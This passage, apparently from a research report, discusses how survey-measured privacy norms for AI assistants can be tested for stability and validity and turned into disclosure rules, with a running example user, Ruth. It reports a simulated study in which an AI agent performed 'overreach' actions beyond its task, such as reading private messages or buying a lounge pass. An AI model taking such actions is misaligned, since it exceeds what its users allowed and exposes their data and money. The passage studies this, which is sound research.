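Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In the controversial cases, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Participants were also less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal on the details they personally considered important. A person may have no settled answer when the choice is that close.

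The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each session's choices and compared the models' predictions. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 80% of possible cases, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Some of this disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 choices, since even a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule agreed with itself only 89% of the time.

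In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with many more people. They analysed answers from 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including the same six pairs of patients shown twice each. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers least often when nearly all the details favoured one patient, and more often when some details favoured each patient.

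There was also weak evidence of drift, as models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Some participants relied more and more on the detail that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or may have worked out what they really thought. A designer should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that reflect clearer views, but can't tell which occurred from the choices alone.

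Unstable answers were harder to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the people who were least stable in both their answers and their models than for those who were most stable in both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as more time passed after training, which matters to developers who train AI systems on such answers.

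These results probably overstate how consistent people's answers are. The analysis includes only 404 of the 1,410 people who started the larger study, and those who return several times and pass every attention check are likely to be more careful than average. The participants were also laypeople with nothing at stake.

The kidney studies give good reason to expect unstable answers where people disagree about an AI's conduct. They cannot show how unstable those answers would be, because choosing between patients differs from rating whether an assistant may share a secret. Neither study reports agreement within a session separately from agreement between sessions, so their figures mix response error with drift. Clayton and colleagues compared the two in a survey about housing developments. Depending on the combination of details, repeat agreement was roughly 80% to 95% within a session and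 roughly 60% to 90% two weeks later. The lower agreement after two weeks suggests some drift in addition to response error.

### Repeat tests about AI

Only a few small studies seem to have asked people twice about an AI's behaviour. The closest to a test of norms is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which is about how an AI model should use what it remembers about a user. Participants compared two replies to the same query and chose the one they would prefer to receive. Ten of them repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons.

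The margin of error would be about 11 points if the comparisons were independent, but it is probably larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. Answers of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" answers to test models. That makes the data more reliable but removes the close calls, where a designer most needs guidance. The question was about personal preference, so the result is only weak evidence of how stable perceived norms are.

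Other evidence comes from people who rate AI output to train models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who gave a neutral reply to a question about Kanye West as a role model a score of 87 once and 54 another time. Another rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. The 47 was probably careless, whereas the first rater may have had no firm view. Widely used datasets seldom include two ratings of the same output by the same person, so researchers usually can't look for such cases.

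Over a longer interval, people's standards may change. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated a set of AI-generated images again after six months. Agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the changes mainly to the rater becoming more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people. With only one rater, the study can't show whether a wider group's standards had changed.

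### A norm that moved during the pandemic

Average ratings in Gerdon's three-country comparison hardly changed over five months, but a major event can shift a norm within a year. In *Challenges of Data-Driven Technologies for Social Inequality and Privacy*, Gerdon (2024) reports a German study that happened to measure a norm shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic and again during its first wave.

In July 2019, he and his co-authors asked 1,401 people to rate one vignette each. The 12 vignettes varied the type of data (health, location or energy use), the recipient (a company or a public authority) and the purpose (personal advice or a public benefit). For health data, the public benefit was detecting and containing infectious diseases. Every vignette stated that the person consented and that the data were anonymous and safe. Respondents were least accepting of sending health data to a public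 authority to fight infectious diseases.

In spring 2020, the researchers gave 627 of the earlier respondents the same vignette again. Acceptance of using health data rose, mainly where the purpose was to fight disease. Acceptance did not change significantly for health data used to give personal advice, or for location and energy data.

The vignettes about other data serve as a comparison group. If people had become more generous in their ratings, or had answered differently because they had seen the survey before, those ratings should have risen too. This comparison works only if acceptance of health data and other data would have changed in the same way without the pandemic. The researchers could not check this because they had only one earlier measurement.

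The rise was significant when the purpose was fighting disease but not when it was personal advice, but that does not prove that the two changes differed. Gerdon compared them directly by counting how many people's ratings had gone up or down, and found no significant difference. Only 203 of the returning participants had rated a health vignette, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The same test did find a clear difference between health data and other data.

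The study also shows why it helps to survey the same people again. In 2020, the researchers surveyed a new sample of 970 people, who rated non-health data lower than the 2019 sample had. The returning participants' ratings did not fall. The two samples differed in age and gender even after weighting, so much of the apparent change was probably due to who took part.

The shift was small, and two measurements cannot show whether it lasted. Gerdon expected acceptance to fall again after the pandemic. An AI system that learned its norms in April 2020 might therefore share health data too freely a few years later, while one that learned them in July 2019 might have been too strict during the emergency.

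### A plan for Ruth's survey

Repeating all 720 vignettes would be expensive and unnecessary. The researchers could instead choose 12, mostly ones where a mistake would be serious or where the average rating is close to the point at which the assistant's behaviour would change, plus a few that almost everyone should judge alike. Each of the 600 respondents would rate one of these before the usual 12 vignettes and again at the end, following Clayton and colleagues' advice to repeat the first task last. Each respondent would give 14 ratings, and 50 people would rate each chosen vignette twice.

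| When | What to repeat | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| End of the session | The first vignette, in the same words | All 600 respondents |
| Two weeks later | The same vignette, among new ones | Everyone who is willing to return |
| Every year, and after a major event | All 12 chosen vignettes, including some the event should not affect | Earlier respondents and a new sample |

The researchers should decide in advance what result would stop them from using a context. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but these would be reasonable:

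- **The average crosses the decision point.** Suppose 30 people return after two weeks and their average rating of a vignette falls from 58 to 46. If individual differences between the two ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the change is about 9 points. A 12-point fall is therefore unlikely to be chance, and an assistant that shares whatever scores at least 50 would behave differently depending on the week of the survey.
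- **Response error makes up more than half the variance.** Suppose the standard deviation of ratings is 30 points, and the difference between two ratings by the same person in one session has a standard deviation of 38. The error variance is then 38² / 2 = 722, out of a total of 900. About 80% of the apparent disagreement is noise, so the spread of ratings reveals little about what people think. This limit should apply only where ratings vary widely. When everyone's settled judgement is near 90, almost all of the small remaining variation will be error, even though the norm is clear.
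- **The norm has moved.** If the yearly average changes by more than its margin of error while the comparison vignettes stay the same, the old figure is out of date. The researchers should then collect new ratings for similar contexts too.

The average rating can stay the same, say at 75, even if individuals often change their answers. A designer can still use that average to set a default for everyone, but should not use one person's single rating to set up that person's assistant.

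A context that fails this check may only need a better vignette. If the vignette left out a detail and respondents assumed something different each time, the researchers could add that detail and ask a new group to rate the revised vignette twice.

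## Checking whether stated norms hold outside the survey

Suppose Ruth's respondents give an average rating of 15 to an assistant that tells a coworker which medicine its user takes, but many of the same people tap "allow" when their own assistants ask to share health details. The survey did not predict their behavior, but it may still have correctly measured what they think an assistant should do. People break norms they hold, and someone in a hurry may tap "allow" without reading the request.

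What counts as a failure therefore depends on the survey question. Answers to "would you allow this?" fail if people act differently in practice. Ratings of whether an act is acceptable fail if people who encounter the real act judge it differently from the description. Behaviour that matches these ratings wouldn't prove them right, because people also allow things they dislike.

### What would test a norm

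Better evidence comes from how people respond when an AI system keeps or breaks the supposed norm.

| Test | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions to a real act | Ruth learns what the assistant told her coworker and rates it | She may judge the result, such as an offer of help, and not the act |
| Complaints | Users report the disclosure to the provider | Nobody complains about a disclosure they never discover |
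| Sanctions | Ruth cuts off the assistant's access to her messages | She may object but need the assistant for her job |
| Judgements by people who were present | A colleague who saw the message says whether it was proper | The colleague may not know what Ruth had agreed to |

A lack of complaints is weak evidence of approval, because people who object to a disclosure may only gossip about it, and the company that provides the assistant may never hear of it.

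The leading validation studies compare survey answers with votes and hiring decisions and use none of these tests, so they mainly check how well surveys predict behaviour. They are still useful here because they show which parts of a survey result tend to hold outside the survey.

### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, origin, education and a few other details. Because researchers know what the leaflets contained, they can estimate how much each detail affected the vote.

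Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared these votes with a survey they ran in 2014. They recruited a random sample of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and analysed the answers of people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such ballots. Each respondent completed ten tasks in one of five formats. Applicants appeared alone or in pairs, described in either a paragraph or a table like a CV. Respondents accepted or rejected each applicant, except in one format that made them choose between two. The researchers also gave this forced-choice format to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

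The errors below are the differences, in percentage points, between the survey and the votes across 21 effects.

| Format | Average error | Largest error | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in text | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Two in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| One applicant in text | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
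| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

Origin had by far the largest effect on the real votes. The rejection rate was 15 to 19 points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from the Netherlands. The survey format that showed two applicants in a table reproduced this gap almost exactly, but the format that described one applicant in text showed no significant effect of origin.

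This failure is hard to see in the average errors because most of the 21 effects were small in the real votes. A survey could miss the one large effect and still be only 4 points off on average. The researchers also used each survey format to predict rejection rates for the real applicants. Predictions from the format that showed two applicants in a table correlated at 0.75 with predictions based on the real votes, compared with only 0.44 for the format that showed one applicant in text.

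Hainmueller and colleagues think people paid more attention when they saw applicants in pairs. More respondents accepted everyone when applicants appeared alone, which pulls every effect towards zero. People who saw pairs also spent about 60% more time on the tasks, but were no more dissatisfied with the survey's length or difficulty.

Even the best format underestimated the overall rejection rate of the real applicants, at 21% compared with 37% in the votes, and no format that let people accept both applicants came closer. This error matters for any assistant that shares whatever scores at least 50. Ruth's researchers also show their vignettes one at a time in text, but they could put two on the same screen and ask for a rating of each.

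However, a close match with the votes would not establish a norm. The Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin, and a voter may believe that origin should not count but still vote against a Turkish applicant in secret. A survey that asked how people ought to vote could correctly find no penalty for origin, even if the votes showed one.

### German employers

*Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) compared the survey answers of employers in Germany with the same employers' real decisions. The researchers sent 3,002 fictitious apprenticeship applications, one to each employer, and recorded which employers invited the applicant to an interview or test. Eight weeks later, they invited the employers to an online survey without revealing that the earlier application had been part of a study.

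The 480 employers who completed the survey each saw eight fictitious applicants, with a short cover letter, a CV and a school certificate on one screen. They rated how likely they were to invite each applicant, then saw all eight together and decided whom to invite.

| | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants invited | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish name (points) | −7.0 | −0.1 |
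| Effect of some college without a degree (points) | +2.8, not significant | −5.0 |

The survey showed no discrimination by name, although employers had invited significantly fewer applicants with Turkish names. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, because the survey estimate had a standard error of only about 1 point. The survey did not match the invitations any better among employers who spent longer on each applicant or who were less inclined to give socially desirable answers.

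The survey failed to predict hiring, but it may have been a better measure of the norm, since ethnic discrimination in hiring is illegal and widely regarded as wrong. Employers could sincerely believe that names should not matter and still favour applicants with German names. Forster and Neugebauer recommend continuing to use factorial surveys to study judgements and attitudes.

The result for education is more worrying. The survey showed a disadvantage for college dropouts that did not appear in the real invitations. The researchers had chosen education because employers may openly consider it, so they expected honest answers. If an artificial setting can change how much such an ordinary detail matters, it might also distort ratings of what is acceptable.

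### Do differences in design explain the result?

Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, argued that the two parts of the German study were too different to compare. Pickett listed differences in the factor levels, the names, the photos, the fixed details and the setting. Forster and Neugebauer (2025) replied in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*. These are the main points of the exchange:

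- **Factor levels.** School grades and social background varied in the survey but not in the real applications, and the survey included applicants with a lower school qualification. Forster and Neugebauer accept that such differences can matter. But when they analysed only survey applicants with the same grades and background as in the real applications, the results did not match any better.
- **Names and photos.** Using identical ones could have made employers suspicious. The photos did affect invitations in the survey, but controlling for them left the effect of a Turkish name at −0.2 points.
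- **Fixed details.** The real applicants lived in Siegen and wrote that they wanted to move back to their home town, where the job was. The survey left this story out. Invitations did not depend on how far the job was from Siegen, but this does not show whether employers believed the story equally for German and Turkish names.
- **Setting.** Employers in the survey knew that they were taking part in a study. This difference is unavoidable, and it is also part of what the comparison was meant to test.

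The reply makes it unlikely that grades, social background or photos explain the whole gap. It doesn't rule out the remaining differences, because the controls for names and photos apply only to the survey. The researchers also repeated the comparison using only the employers who had completed the survey, but this left just 480 real applications, about 240 for each type of name. The resulting margin of error is about 9 points, too wide to distinguish an effect of −7 points from zero.

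Differences in design may also help explain why the Swiss survey performed better. The German employers first judged applicants one at a time, and the Swiss formats with one applicant likewise underestimated discrimination by origin. However, the employers made their final choices with all eight applicants on one page, so judging applicants one at a time can't be the full explanation. The decisions also differed in that interviewing an applicant takes up an employer's time, whereas voting for an applicant takes no more effort than voting against one.

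### A misdirected email

*What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?* describes a smaller experiment on a decision that takes very little effort. Petzold and Wolbring randomly divided 280 German students into two groups. Half received an email meant for someone else, saying he had won a scholarship and had to accept it within a month. The other half saw a screenshot of such an email and said how likely they would be to alert the sender.

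In the survey, 66.5% of the answers were "definitely", but only 37.9% of the students who received the email replied. Both groups were more helpful when the email was about a full-time scholarship of €897 a month than when it was about €100 a month for books. Whether the recipient's name was German or Arabic made no significant difference in either group.

Petzold and Wolbring conclude that surveys are better at identifying what influences behaviour than at predicting how often it occurs. Their data support this only loosely, since the larger scholarship raised the real reply rate by about 20 percentage points but moved survey answers by only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. The experiment was also too small to reveal much about discrimination. Its margin of error for the effect of an Arabic name on real replies was about 18 percentage points, so it could easily have missed an effect as large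 as the one in the German hiring study.

They suggest that survey answers predict behaviour best when there is little social pressure to answer in a particular way, or when following the norm requires little sacrifice. Answers should predict behaviour worst when the proper answer is easy to give but acting on it requires a lot of sacrifice. Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, are developing this idea into a general framework. Behaviour is least useful for checking a survey of norms when following the norm requires a lot of sacrifice, because people then have the strongest reasons to break a norm they accept.

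### What people tell ChatGPT

Tran and colleagues describe a similar gap among ChatGPT users, a "stark disconnect" between concern and behaviour. Although 82% of participants called chatbot conversations sensitive, 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed their personal finances.

At least 29% of the participants must have both called the conversations sensitive and discussed their health (82 + 47 − 100). They did not necessarily contradict themselves, because sensitive information needs protection but can still be shared with some people.

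The disclosures and the vignettes also concern different flows of information. A user who asks ChatGPT about a rash sends health information to the chatbot, whereas in the vignettes someone passes the conversation on to another organisation. A user can accept the first flow and still object to the second.

Other answers suggest that users make such distinctions. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average willingness to let chatbots use their chat history for more personalised answers was 63, compared with 17 for access to their email. Users may also disclose things reluctantly. On average, they doubted that their conversations would stay private, and some may have had no other affordable source of advice.

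To test the stated norm, researchers would have to tell users about a real transfer of their conversations and ask whether they find it acceptable. If most accepted it after rejecting the same transfer in a vignette, that would be evidence against the survey's result. The fact that users typed the information into ChatGPT is not evidence against that result.

### Permissions for AI agents

Studies of permissions come closer to the decisions an AI agent has to make. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans to "train" an imaginary personal assistant. Participants answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data to complete a task, choosing from share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always. Five of the questions included data that the task did not require.

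Participants chose "always share" in 56% of cases about entertainment but only 22% of cases about finance. Among travel cases, they chose it in 44% of those involving a calendar and 18% of those involving cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans.

Wu and colleagues report that people often shared too much, meaning more than the data the researchers had listed as necessary. When participants wrongly thought that a task required some data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. These answers are clearer evidence that participants misunderstood the task than that they held a norm.

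The researchers then built a model that predicted participants' permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy when it had some of the person's earlier answers and 66.9% when it had none. The reported precision and recall suggest that about 70% of the test answers were the same, so always guessing that answer would be right about 70% of the time. More importantly, the model predicted answers to other questions in the same survey, and the study did not observe participants reacting to an assistant that had actually shared their data.

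Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared people's stated preferences with their decisions while supervising an agent. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, first said whether an assistant should do each of eight example actions automatically, only after asking, or never. The actions involved spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, or reading private information.

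Participants then supervised an agent through a simulated day with 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the agent's task. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond it, and Yan calls these overreach.

| How permission worked | Participants | Requests per person | Overreach that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved or denied every action | 34 | 18 | 40% |
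| An AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user | 44 | 10 | 46% |
| The user set standing rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 60% |

The standing rules gave less protection mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the requests. A person had approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under these rules. Yan assigned some later participants only to the standing rules, which weakens the random comparison, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

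The same seven actions therefore went ahead much more often under one permission system than another. This suggests that the approvals depended partly on the system and did not simply express norms. An agent trained on them would partly learn the effects of the interface. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They similarly warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and should not be treated as stable preferences.

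An action described as "overreach" can still be acceptable. When participants had to decide on every action, 88% approved the agent's unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% approved reading private messages.

In Yan's study, outcomes matched participants' earlier preferences about 75% of the time when they approved every action and 74% when a model reviewed the actions. Response error, rather than wrong stated preferences, could account for much of the mismatch, because people repeat only about 77% of their choices within a single conjoint survey. But that 77% measures something different from Yan's match rates, and Yan did not repeat the example questions to measure how consistent these participants were. The day was also simulated, so nobody's real messages or money were at stake.

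### A test with real acts by an agent

To validate norms for AI conduct, researchers should ask the same people to judge a vignette and, later, a real act by an AI agent. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) used a similar design to study behaviour. Hungarian internet users rated how willing they would be to donate their social media data to research. Nine months later, 769 of them received a real request.

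Of these people, 62% consented but only 21% completed the donation. Stated willingness correlated with donating at 0.28. Even among those who gave the highest possible rating, only about 35% donated. Participants had to download their data from several platforms, upload it and fill in a long questionnaire, so the study partly measured patience and technical skill. A test of a norm can avoid this problem by asking people to judge an act the agent has already carried out.

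Ruth's researchers could recruit 300 people to use a real assistant that manages their calendars. Each participant would bring a coworker who also agrees to take part. The participants would consent to the assistant sometimes answering the coworker's questions without asking first. The study would have four steps:

1. All participants rate a set of vignettes. In one, the assistant tells a coworker that the user is busy. In another, it says that the user is at the dentist.
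2. Two weeks later, the researchers randomly divide participants into four groups of 75. In two groups, the assistant really gives one of these answers to the coworker. The other two groups rate one of the two vignettes again.
3. Participants whose assistant has acted see exactly what it said and rate how acceptable this was, in the same words as before. They do so immediately, before they know whether the answer caused any trouble.
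4. The researchers ask the coworkers for their judgement, and record complaints and changes to the assistant's settings.

The groups that rate a vignette twice show how much ratings change without any real act. These are some invented results:

| What the assistant tells the coworker | Group | First vignette rating | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is busy | Real act | 82 | 85 |
| The user is busy | Vignette again | 82 | 80 |
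| The user is at the dentist | Real act | 35 | 58 |
| The user is at the dentist | Vignette again | 35 | 37 |

The rating for mentioning the dentist rises by 23 points after the real act but by only 2 when people see the vignette again. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for the 21-point difference is about 10, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The vignette ratings correctly showed that people prefer the vaguer answer, but the rating for mentioning the dentist was too low. An assistant with a threshold of 50 would therefore withhold a detail that these users accept. Participants may rate the real act higher because they trust their own coworkers more than the unnamed coworker in the vignette. The researchers could test this by adding trust as a factor.

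They should also check whether individuals who rate the vignette higher tend to rate the real act higher. Response error limits this correlation even when people judge both in the same way. A standard correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of vignette ratings × reliability of act ratings)

Reliability is the correlation between two ratings of the same thing by the same people. If it is 0.7 for both the vignette ratings and the ratings of the real act, and the observed correlation between the two is 0.55, the corrected correlation is 0.55 / 0.7 ≈ 0.79. The researchers can measure the reliability of the vignette ratings from the groups that rate the vignettes twice. For the real act, they would have to ask for a second rating or assume that the ratings are equally reliable.

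The design has two limits. Participants have agreed that the assistant may sometimes answer without asking them first, which could make them more tolerant than ordinary users. The vignettes should therefore mention the same agreement. Researchers also cannot ethically test whether people object by having an assistant tell managers about their employees' antidepressants.

For serious disclosures, researchers would have to study real cases that they did not stage. With users' permission, they could draw a random sample of disclosures from assistants' logs and ask the user, the recipient and anyone else present to judge what the assistant did. Other people would rate vignettes describing the same events without knowing those judgements. The sample should include disclosures that nobody complained about, because a sample made up only of complaints would make almost every kind of disclosure look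 unacceptable.

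## Deciding what the AI should do in each context

Even when a norm is stable, widely shared and valid outside the survey, someone still has to decide whether an AI assistant should follow it, how much agreement is enough, and what the assistant should do when people disagree.

### Objections to taking norms from surveys

People can accept things that are wrong. Reinecke and Earp, who proposed the wider research on relational norms with three co-authors, call measuring existing norms "a first step" towards finding out which norms are appropriate. Like Nissenbaum, they would then judge those norms on ethical grounds. One reason is that norms change. Over the past century, doctors have gone from making decisions with little input from patients to making them together with patients. An assistant that followed a survey from the earlier period might have told the doctor about a diagnosis but kept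 it from the patient.

Reinecke and Earp describe several ways to give survey judgements some weight without treating them as final. A judgement that many people share counts as evidence if it is robust and responds to relevant reasons. It counts for less if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of details in a vignette. When groups disagree because they hold different but reasonable ethical commitments, each view deserves comparable weight. Researchers can also use a procedure called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, which combines the public's preferences with expert judgement and ethical principles to reach a policy recommendation.

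A majority can also approve of behavior that wrongs a minority. Most employees might accept an assistant that tells managers who takes psychiatric medication, because most employees don't take any. Reporting each group's answers separately helps only if the researchers think of the right groups and recruit enough of their members. Some protections therefore should not depend on a survey.

Respondents may know too little about the case. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a public consultation, notes that participants judged AI replies in isolation. They did not have to consider, for example, what would happen if a model wrote targeted political messages on a large scale.

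Discussion can change such answers. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested three ways for 746 people to help divide an AI safety budget. Participants joined a discussion, had an AI agent represent them in one, or gave their views to a single AI model that then decided alone. Their views changed significantly after each process, and more after joining a discussion than after being represented in one. However, the other members of the discussion were four AI agents, so participants may have been persuaded rather than better informed. In any case, respondents know more about which disclosures would upset them than about how often an AI system leaks data, so researchers should ask experts about the leaks.

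In some contexts, law or professional duty already determines what the AI should do. US law would generally forbid a clinic's AI system from telling employers about patients' health without authorization, even if 90% of respondents wanted it to. But the law leaves many everyday disclosures open, such as whether an assistant may tell a friend that Ruth is busy.

The hardest objection to answer is that norms for AI are still forming, and the systems people are judging may be shaping them. If most assistants share calendars by default, people may get used to it and rate it as acceptable, and developers could then cite those ratings to defend the default. Researchers can look for this effect by surveying people before and after they start using an assistant, along with people who never use one. If approval rose only among users, that would suggest that using the assistant changed their views,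 but it would not show whether they had learned that sharing is harmless or had merely stopped noticing it.

### What surveys contribute

Without a survey, developers would have to rely on their own views of what is acceptable. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that AI should follow principles "widely held to be fair". People may accept the result of a fair process even when they disagree with it.

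People may consider other processes fairer than a survey. Most of Anthis and colleagues' participants preferred joining the discussion themselves, and they liked giving their views to a single AI model least. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between those two options and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Survey respondents also give their views to someone else who decides, so they may feel similarly left out.

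On the other hand, a survey can count everyone's answers equally. In a separate experiment with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that agents told to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence on the group's budget.

Surveys can also make an AI system more predictable if developers turn the results into public rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people could not debate where the boundaries should lie, and the model would make all those decisions. If developers publish a rule that a workplace assistant tells managers when an employee is busy, but not why, Ruth can know what to expect before she tells the assistant anything.

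Finally, surveys show what the people affected expect. Ruth confides in the assistant partly because of what she thinks it will do with the information. Disclosing it against her expectations can harm her, even if the designers have a good argument for doing so.

### The reasons behind a rating

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences are a poor guide for AI even when researchers measure them accurately. A choice may reflect a person's values, habit, addiction or social pressure, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Preferences also leave out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste, even though each group could give arguments that the other might answer.

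The same problem can arise with ratings. Two respondents might both give a 10 to an assistant that tells Ruth's manager about her medicine. One believes employees should control their medical information, while the other fears the manager will gossip. A guarantee of confidentiality would satisfy only the second, but the researchers would see this in the ratings only if they had included the guarantee as a factor.

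Edelman and colleagues also criticize principles written in plain language. A student might ask an AI system told to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the concepts would do some of both. The instruction does not specify which kind of help matters.

The proposed "thick models of value" represent values in a structured way, including how they are justified and how they relate to one another. One example is Klingefjord and colleagues' Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". After reflecting, they considered whether she could consult trusted mentors or connect the choice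 to her own faith.

Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. The researchers combine these judgements into a graph to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

Critics could object that the interview removes people's beliefs along with their slogans. Someone who believes that abortion is wrong may not accept "consult trusted mentors" as a statement of that belief. The designers also make an ethical choice when they decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. Interviewing people about all of Ruth's 720 contexts would be slow, so the researchers could use ratings for most contexts and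 save interviews for those where people disagree.

### A procedure for turning approval into rules

Ruth's researchers could turn their results into rules in five steps:

1. **Remove contexts that law or rights already settle.** If the company promises always to respect a user's request for privacy, the 240 vignettes in which Ruth has asked for it need no approval threshold.
2. **Set aside unreliable contexts.** These include any in which people's answers changed substantially or did not match their reactions to real acts.
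3. **Choose approval thresholds** before seeing the results, based on the harm that mistakes would cause.
4. **Apply the thresholds in each main population group,** such as employees and managers.
5. **Send the remaining contexts elsewhere.** The assistant either asks the user or uses its discretion.

For this purpose, respondents should say whether each act is acceptable, yes or no, because converting ratings into yes-or-no answers can introduce bias. The researchers can then require the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed the threshold:

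lower bound = p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed share who approve and n is the number of answers. With a threshold of 80%, the same observed approval can pass or fail:

| Observed approval | Answers | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 360 | 81% | Pass |
| 85% | 120 | 79% | Fail |

These numbers fit Ruth's survey. If the researchers spread their 7,200 answers over the 480 vignettes that remain after the first step, each combination of role and relationship gets 360 answers. Splitting these by purpose leaves 120 for each narrower context.

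If the researchers test only the broader contexts, which pass more easily, they could miss purposes with much lower approval. For example, 85% approval for a health coach that shares information with Ruth's doctor could be the average of 97% when the doctor wants to help, 95% when the doctor is checking something she said, and 63% when the doctor is curious. A rule for the broader context would then allow the coach to share information to satisfy the doctor's curiosity. A context with 85% approval needs about 200 answers to pass, so testing all 60 combinations of role, relationship and purpose would take about 1,000 respondents instead of 600.

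#### Agreement in each group

An overall average can also hide a disagreement between groups. If approval is 95% among managers and 65% among employees, with 180 answers from each group, the average is 80%. The lower bound for the whole sample is 76%, which would pass a threshold of 75%, but the lower bound for employees is only 58%. The assistant should not act as if the two groups share a norm.

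Testing each group separately requires more answers. If 85% of both groups approve and each has 180 answers, both narrowly fail the 80% threshold, even though their combined sample passes. Adding more groups also makes it more likely that at least one will fail by chance. With five groups of 200 people and a true approval rate of 88% in each, this would happen about a third of the time. Researchers should therefore choose a few groups in advance, based on who would be affected differently.

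#### Asking the user or using discretion

The assistant should usually ask Ruth when the information is hers and she can answer in time. But it should not ask about everything, because people who receive many requests tend to approve them without much thought, as participants did in Yan's simulated workday.

Letting the assistant use its discretion is more suitable when the user cannot answer, or when the decision isn't only hers. For example, Ruth cannot consent on behalf of a coworker whose divorce she has mentioned. The assistant still needs guidance in such cases. OpenAI recommends that AI agents minimise irreversible actions, keep actions proportionate to their purpose and avoid bad surprises. The assistant could therefore give a vague answer first, since it can add details later but cannot take them back.

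### How thresholds should depend on harm

A single threshold of 80% would treat revealing that Ruth is busy and naming her medicine as equally serious. A better method compares the harm of sharing wrongly (D), the harm of refusing wrongly (R), and the cost of interrupting her with a question (A). If p is the chance that sharing is acceptable, the expected harms are:

- sharing: (1 − p) × D
- refusing: p × R
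- asking: A

The assistant should choose the option with the lowest expected harm. It should share when p is above 1 − A/D, refuse when p is below A/R, and ask in between. If asking is impossible or too costly, there is only one threshold, D / (D + R). These are some invented values:

| Request | D | R | A | Share above | Refuse below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Ruth is busy | 4 | 5 | 2 | 50% | 40% |
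| Her appointments this week | 10 | 5 | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| The medicine she takes | 40 | 5 | 2 | 95% | 40% |
| Her medicine, when she is unconscious and a paramedic asks | 40 | 400 | Impossible | 9% | 9% |

The threshold for naming her medicine falls from 95% to 9% in the emergency, mainly because a wrong refusal could kill her. When the assistant can ask, it should share only if the estimate's lower bound is above the higher threshold, and refuse only if the upper bound is below the lower one. In the emergency, it must either share or refuse, so the researchers should compare the estimate itself with the threshold.

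The next table applies the thresholds for appointments to four requests made to Ruth's workplace assistant. The figures are invented, with 200 answers from each group and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Who asks, and why | Permission | Employees who approve | Managers who approve | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, to help while Ruth is ill | Given | 94% (91–97) | 92% (88–96) | Share |
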